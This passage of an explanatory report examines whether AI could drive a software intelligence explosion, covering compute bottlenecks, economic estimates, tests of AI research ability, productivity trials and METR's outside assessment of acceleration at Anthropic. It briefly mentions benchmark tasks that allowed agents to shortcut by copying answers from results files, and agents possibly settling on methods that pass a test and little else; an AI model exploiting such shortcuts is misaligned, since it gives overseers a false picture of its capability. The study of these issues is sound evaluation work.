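The results differ by a factor of less than three with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 150 with a thousand times. So even an accurate measurement of a modest speed-up today would leave the later stages of an explosion very uncertain.

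The ceilings matter because ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, but each improvement takes more effort than the last, so progress must slow. A ceiling of 30 would still allow a dramatic burst of progress first, but a ceiling of 2 would not.

If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but runaway progress requires higher returns to research. r must exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent, rather than just 1. This threshold is about 1.8 in Greenblatt's formula. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research spending, which would leave labour an exponent of one-third and raise the threshold to 3, above most of the estimates of r. If σ is above 1, the threshold goes back to 1.

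### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, training compute and the cost of renting chips. If companies minimise their costs, researchers can estimate σ from how companies change their mix of chips and staff as prices change. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes.

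They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than on raw computing power. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on chips. When buyers spend a growing share on something as its relative price rises, they usually cannot replace it easily. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

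The same spending therefore looks like substitution if the input is chips and like dependence if it is large experiments. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is the input in the second estimate. A third also seems far too low, given the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute. An error of the same factor every year would not matter, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be invalid, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

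The higher estimate is fragile too. When they calculated chip prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both helped write, calls their findings inconclusive.

### Could better thinking replace computing power?

Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where a 2014 study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch argued that at this value a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a weak guide to AI. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.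 They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because unlimited researchers could get more out of today's chips. They could design better experiments, test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early and make every piece of code more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. If so, a shortage of chips would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones.

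Small tests support the idea that better choices save computing power. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an AI agent that planned which research directions to spend effort on beat a rival agent on a set of code optimisation tasks and puzzles, with fewer attempts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave a research agent much faster chips for eight projects. The average score of its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, because the agent was weak at designing experiments. Agents like these are limited more by their judgement than by their chips, though agents with better judgement would presumably reach the chip limit sooner.

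The history of the field also suggests that testing a good idea need not take much computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more computing power than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and so could be checked without training a whole model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 at full speed could repeat in about eleven hours.

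These figures understate the computation required, because Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failures and most later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed an appreciable amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, partly because researchers had more hardware to use. If the trend continues, such an innovation will typically need about 10²⁴ operations in 2028. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at full speed, that would cost a little under $600,000. A large laboratory could afford many such experiments, but not one for every idea that a million automated researchers might have.

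### Do small experiments predict large models?

Davidson also points out that researchers need computing power because it lets them run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow during an explosion, so the objection that one of them is fixed no longer applies.

A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those near the frontier, which advances as better algorithms make the largest model a laboratory can train more capable. A test at 1% of the size of the largest training run still uses 1% as much computing power, so the laboratory can run no more of these tests than before.

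Davidson thinks that if this argument were right, progress in algorithms would already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence that such experiments are not an absolute requirement. It is weaker evidence that they hardly matter, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period and may have compensated for having fewer experiments. If Davidson is right that the number of possible experiments fell, this also undermines Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, which assumes that number stayed constant.

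Researchers at the leading laboratories report that small tests can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests could also lead a laboratory to reject excellent methods. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it later transformed much larger models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones a key crux of the debate.

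Even a method that researchers can discover with little compute may bring most of its benefit in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found this pattern with the transformer. Compared with the older network design it replaced, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Ho. It is less certain that such methods account for most of the measured progress, because the paper's estimate relies on extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. Progress from better data may also depend less on the size of training runs, and Ho suggests that laboratories could perhaps achieve explosive progress just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

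Ho leans towards thinking that shortages of computing power will prevent an explosion, and Davidson leans the other way, but their estimates are close. Davidson put the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, on existing hardware, at between 10% and 40%. Ho put the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%.

### Training time, data and human work

Experiments and training runs also take time. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100 chips, working at a third of full speed, would last about five weeks. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter. But if a new method halves the computing power required, a laboratory can train either an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Shortening the runs therefore reduces the improvement in each generation. Some experiments also have to wait for the results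 of others, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out.

Data can limit progress, but it can also reduce the need for chips. A large model can produce training material for a smaller one (distillation). Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the computing power to train. But developers must train the larger model first, and copying it does not produce a better one. Practice tasks with answers a computer can check are more promising, because AI systems could help write them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that the supply of these tasks will grow more easily than gains from filtering existing text.

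Human work is a different kind of limit, because AI can gradually take it over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many separate tasks, some of which only people can do, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If people still had to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could make research at most about 6 times as productive. If they had to do a tenth, the maximum would be about 370 times, because they could concentrate on the tasks that remained. Amdahl's law would allow only a tenfold gain in that second case. The model may be too optimistic about code review at Anthropic, where the amount of work for people grows with the amount of code that Claude writes.

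Tadepalli finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough to support an explosion. In 80% of his simulations, the tighter limit is how quickly the computing power needed to run AI falls, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Explosions occur in 49% of the simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability. Automated researchers also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and adding that limit could only make an explosion less likely.

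### Chips and electricity

Assuming a fixed number of chips is reasonable for a few months but not for several years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI chips. In Greenblatt's formula, one year of that growth would by itself make research 1.7 times as fast.

Three years of such growth would multiply the stock of computing power by 36, and the added chips would need electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a million would draw up to 700 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a medium-sized nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, but demand for electricity will keep rising unless efficiency improves as fast as the stock of computing power grows.

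Local opposition is already slowing construction. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 and have abandoned $85 billion worth in three years, according to Economist figures cited in the same paper. Funding could also run short. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they still rely largely on outside investors to pay for their chips. If investors lost confidence, the supply of computing power would grow more slowly just when automated researchers could make the most use of it.

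### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI could also help relieve the shortage of chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. According to the paper, AI will probably automate the software loop first and the production loop last.

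An explosion might need only the first loop (which Forethought calls a software explosion), the first two (an AI-technology explosion) or all three (a full-stack explosion). Most of the argument about computing power concerns the software explosion. Someone who believes a shortage of chips would stop it could still expect one of the others, because better chip designs and new factories would relieve the shortage.

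Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but their order fits the history of chips, where returns to research have been much higher than most estimates for software.

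The feedback loops that seem most likely to keep accelerating are the slowest. A new model takes weeks or months to train, a new chip usually takes a year or more to design and manufacture, and a new chip factory takes several years to build. Automation might shorten all of these, but construction crews and machine makers would have to speed up as well as programmers. Decades of AI progress within a year or two would therefore almost certainly have to come from software, where a fixed supply of chips matters most.

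## How much AI research can AI do in tests?

An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do research, and developers and outside researchers have been testing how much today's systems can do. They give AI agents pieces of real research and compare the results with people's. Agents now match or beat skilled people at many tasks that have a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate. They do much worse at deciding what is worth trying and whether the evidence is good enough. Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters in AI research, where much of the work is raising a known score.

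### Tests that agents have outgrown

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the analysis and report the correct results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, according to Anthropic. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the best newer agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others missed only one. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in an additional set, drawn mostly from fields that the original left out, such as physics and engineering.

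The corrections show that a benchmark can mislead while agents are still bad at it, because its faults are hard to spot until agents get far enough to run into them. The original 45 tasks contained 15 errors, and 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a results file already in the folder. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks with OpenAI's own agent software but only 51% with another program, so a low score can result from poor software as well as from a weak model.

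Rerunning someone else's analysis is a prerequisite for original research rather than an example of it. PaperBench is more demanding because the agent has to replicate a machine learning paper by writing the code itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that a tree of requirements divides the replication into smaller and smaller weighted parts, and a language model marks each of the smallest parts as a pass or a fail. If the method counts for 40% and the experiments for 60%, an agent that gets the method and half the experiments right scores 70%, even if it doesn't reproduce the paper's main finding.

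In RE-Bench, agents and human experts attempt the same seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the many tests in which a program scores the result against a measure fixed in advance. Such tests are objective and easy to repeat, but they leave out research whose success nobody can define beforehand.

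AI developers are also running out of useful tests. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the second half of 2026, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. OpenAI replaced one older test because scores were nearing the maximum and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable.

OpenAI and Anthropic now test models on problems from their own laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of 41 real bugs in research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), which is below OpenAI's threshold for rating a model's ability to improve AI as "High". In Anthropic's test, CoBench, a model sees the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and has to diagnose a fault that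 engineers later traced. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

Both tests use problems whose causes people have already found. A researcher with a disappointing result often doesn't know whether the experiment has a bug or the idea is bad, and a high score on either test wouldn't show that AI can answer that harder question.

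### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would.

| | Date | Speed-up | Running time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3 times | 67% |
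| Skilled person, after 4 to 8 hours | – | about 4 times | 75% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 52 times | 98.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | about 70 times | 98.6% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, as Data Science Dojo reports it, and appears to be from the same test.

The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 or 70 times faster. Code that experts had already tuned would have much less room for improvement. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than the multiples, since every model starts from the same code. In eleven months, AI went from slightly worse than a person given a working day to far better. Nobody has reported how much a team of people could speed up the code in a month.

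OpenAI runs a similar test on a single H100 chip and scores each solution by the share of training time it removes. The best human solution removes 72%, making training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beats OpenAI's previous model on this test, but OpenAI warns that tuning a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a frontier training run.

### A research problem with a score attached

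In April 2026 Anthropic asked agents to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This was a problem in AI safety rather than code to improve. It matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

The researchers measured success between two limits. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does by itself. The ceiling was how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap that it closed:

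gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, closing 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and closing 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed and tested hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment themselves. Two people probably work around 80 hours in a week, so the agents had about ten times as much working time, and the result does not show that they were better per hour. But a laboratory can easily afford ten times as many hours at that price.

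A more serious limit is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and a way of supervising AI is not much use if it fails on the models people deploy. Agents that can check their score repeatedly may well settle on methods that work on the test and little else, although human researchers do this too.

Anthropic calls the trial an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues group it with the automatically scored tests. Both are partly right. Nobody told the agents how to solve the problem, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress.

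### Six days to write a publishable paper

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test without such a number. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each team's research question to an agent, and the teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

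One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's parameters. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a change in the data has reduced the accuracy of a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and web access.

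Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the other a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand." The graders did find a few minor results interesting.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. A person had to fix only one technical fault. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on the subject expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The same group's median estimate of the chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

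The agents failed mainly on judgement. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped them after small tests on data they had invented or picked by hand. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. One grader called this "a huge leap" from a handful of failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

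AI reviewers, which the agents consulted as they worked, had spotted many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, developers might be able to solve the problem quickly by using AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. The trial can't show that this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

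Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. But a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software produced most of the same faults, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The team has not tested the strongest models. It could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

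Some AI-written papers have done better with conference reviewers. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored high enough to be accepted. Kirgis and colleagues regard such successes as weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accepted one weak paper in five, someone who submitted ten weak papers would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

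### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale, by looking at single decisions. From records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

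Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The 13-point gain is about twice the sampling error expected with only 129 moments, so there probably was an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which people had gone wrong, and almost any sensible alternative might have beaten their choice. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, models beat it only about 20% of the time. Assuming the judge never called a tie, a model with these two success rates would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions had room for improvement, which seems a lot for experienced people. The test is better evidence that a model could usefully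 question a researcher's plans than that it could run the project alone.

METR found a similar split between tasks when it assessed Mythos 5.1 for AI research. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, though METR suspects Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks. It performed below expert level on an open-ended research task that required a written report, and on a test of conceptual arguments. In findings Anthropic published with the model, METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR had access to the model for only ten working days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

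Judgement also includes knowing which of your results to trust. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers on CORE-Bench, their confidence averaged 32%, although they were right 93% of the time. Their confidence was also no better than guesswork at separating right answers from wrong ones, so correcting for underconfidence would not show which answers to trust. An automated laboratory using these agents would have to check every result or accept some errors without knowing where they were.

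### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

AI research may need less of this judgement than the tests suggest. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. Much of his confidence comes from progress in mathematics, where models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

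In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that there were about 10,000 agents. If all of them worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work in total, or about 100 years of continuous work.

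A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

In August, before either of these results, Ord warned against reading too much into AI's proofs, arguing in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one layer of mathematics. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra after that, and mathematicians moved on to other work. The layers above proof include asking good questions and opening new fields, such as probability theory, which let people ask questions that nobody could previously put into words.

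Ord argues that there are too many possible mathematical questions for AI to find the interesting ones by searching through them all. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length, and those that fit on one line of a journal already outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones this way. Being able to judge whether a question is interesting would not be enough either, because there isn't time to look at each one. Mathematicians somehow home in on good questions without generating most of the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this, though he accepts that it may learn to, perhaps quickly. Nobody has a good test of the skill, so developers have no good way to train it.

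Patel accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so he reasons that a great deal must be possible without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to. An AI laboratory wants methods that improve its models, and it can use them without knowing why they work. It also already has its questions, such as how to get a more capable model from the same computing power.

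As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as a useful way to pass information along a sequence. On this view, much of AI progress comes from combining known ideas and trying them persistently, and AI now excels at this.

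Patel is right that AI research supplies plenty of ready-made questions, but the answers are much harder to check. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which it made progress are about 9%. That is an excellent result in mathematics, because a failed attempt wastes only time and a computer can often verify a successful one. In AI research, testing an idea can require an expensive training run, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also notes that much AI research involves sparser and more expensive feedback than the tests provide. Researchers therefore have to predict what will work before they pay to test it.

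It is also unclear how much direction the agents needed on Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, a person chose the most promising route and the agents then worked through it.

The tests of AI research fit Patel's argument when agents can easily check their work against a score. Agents succeeded at speeding up code and closing the supervision gap. The two NeurIPS questions were also well defined, and one asked for a specific tool, but the agents had no single score to measure their success, and they gave up on good ideas too early. Patel's case for rapid automation is therefore strong for work such as making code efficient, but weaker for deciding which small result deserves a large experiment. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier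 AI development depends on open-ended research of the kind they tested. If most of it consists of raising known scores, their agents' failures will do little to slow it down.

### Do people work faster with AI?

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone, but the speedup is hard to measure. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The margin of error ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was probably not due to chance.

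That result is out of date, because the tools have improved a lot. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

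METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helped, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some also failed to finish tasks they had to do without it.

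Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI saves 18 of the 40 hours, or 45%. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

The true speed-up for these programmers is therefore probably at least as large as the estimates, though this isn't certain. Some of them worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes their recorded times unreliable. Others chose different kinds of task when they could use AI, so the time saved may not reflect the value of the work. METR considers the trial only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

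A smaller trial found a clearer benefit. Nadgir and colleagues had people try to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with or without an AI agent. Using an agent roughly halved the time. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent were unfinished at the three-hour limit, while every attempt with one succeeded in time. METR's programmers probably had less to gain from an agent because they were working on their own projects, whereas reproducing a paper requires understanding a stranger's code.

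METR is now considering other designs. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop programmers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but it would learn less about their normal work. It could also let some programmers use AI for everything and others for nothing, but it expects even more of them would refuse to take part.

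## Is AI already speeding up research inside the laboratories?

METR's trials relied on volunteers, many of whom no longer want to work without AI, even for pay. The laboratories have better evidence because they keep records of their own staff, experiments and models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of this data, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much more of its own. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. An intelligence explosion would also require these faster improvements to speed up later ones, and a single doubling is not enough to establish that.

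### What the companies disclose

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited the company's figures. That share alone doesn't show that work is faster, because an engineer saves no time if checking Claude's code takes as long as writing it would have.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output had been flat since 2021 but began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked unaided for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Claude's share of the code is probably well above 80%. If it were exactly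 80%, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, which does not fit Anthropic's account of engineers who mostly direct and review.

Code is only part of research. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026. Even if Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if people hand over the easiest work first. The 26% figure also depends on who counts as leading the work when a person picks the question and Claude plans the experiments.

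Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecast approvingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The forecast assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first, but the agents' poor results on open-ended research give some reason to doubt this.

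In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This shows that its researchers use agents heavily, but the company may not have needed all of that work. For example, a researcher can have three agents each run a different version of an experiment, then use only one of the results.

OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If agents completed 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. The figure does not measure how long each intervention took, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of debugging.

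### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research an Anthropic employee does if they produce eight times as much code. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, AI helps with nothing else, and code and other work contribute equally to research, then eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

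The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and running experiments, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. The table shows three situations that would all produce eight times as much code.

| Can code replace other work? | How much faster coding became | Time now spent coding | Research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
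| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so coding must have become 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. That leaves them far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough for the same rise. A company could find out which row applies by recording how its researchers divide their time.

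The quality of the code matters more than the economics. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, and they wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they used it. If Anthropic's code now takes about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, the gain in research per person fell to about twofold. Researchers may also be writing programs that contribute little and that they would never have written by hand. After weighing these problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold.

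By Greenblatt's method, a 2.5-fold gain per researcher makes research about 1.7 times as fast and overall AI progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff have reported growing speed-ups from AI. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a forum post by wunan, who doubted the numbers. In March 2026 the median was 4x. By October, staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

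These numbers would be remarkable if they were literally true. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that, if AI tools really gave Anthropic a fourfold speed-up, the company would be indifferent between keeping them and giving them up to have every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely in April 2026.

People are poor judges of their own speed with AI. The programmers in METR's early 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

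Accurate answers from staff can also mislead. In its own survey, METR (2026) separated speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (how much more a worker produces that the team or its leaders would want). For example, a researcher might spend half of an eight-hour day on essential work that AI does not speed up, and the other half on charts and side projects that AI makes 20 times as fast. The day would then produce what once took 84 hours, 80 of them side work. If an hour of side work done without AI is worth only 5% as much as an hour of essential work, those 80 hours are worth four essential hours. The researcher does over ten times as much work, but it is worth the same as eight hours of essential work without AI.

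### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. It looked mainly at how fast the models were improving, rather than how fast people felt they were working. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

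METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Different assumptions about the difficulty of tasks give speed-ups from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

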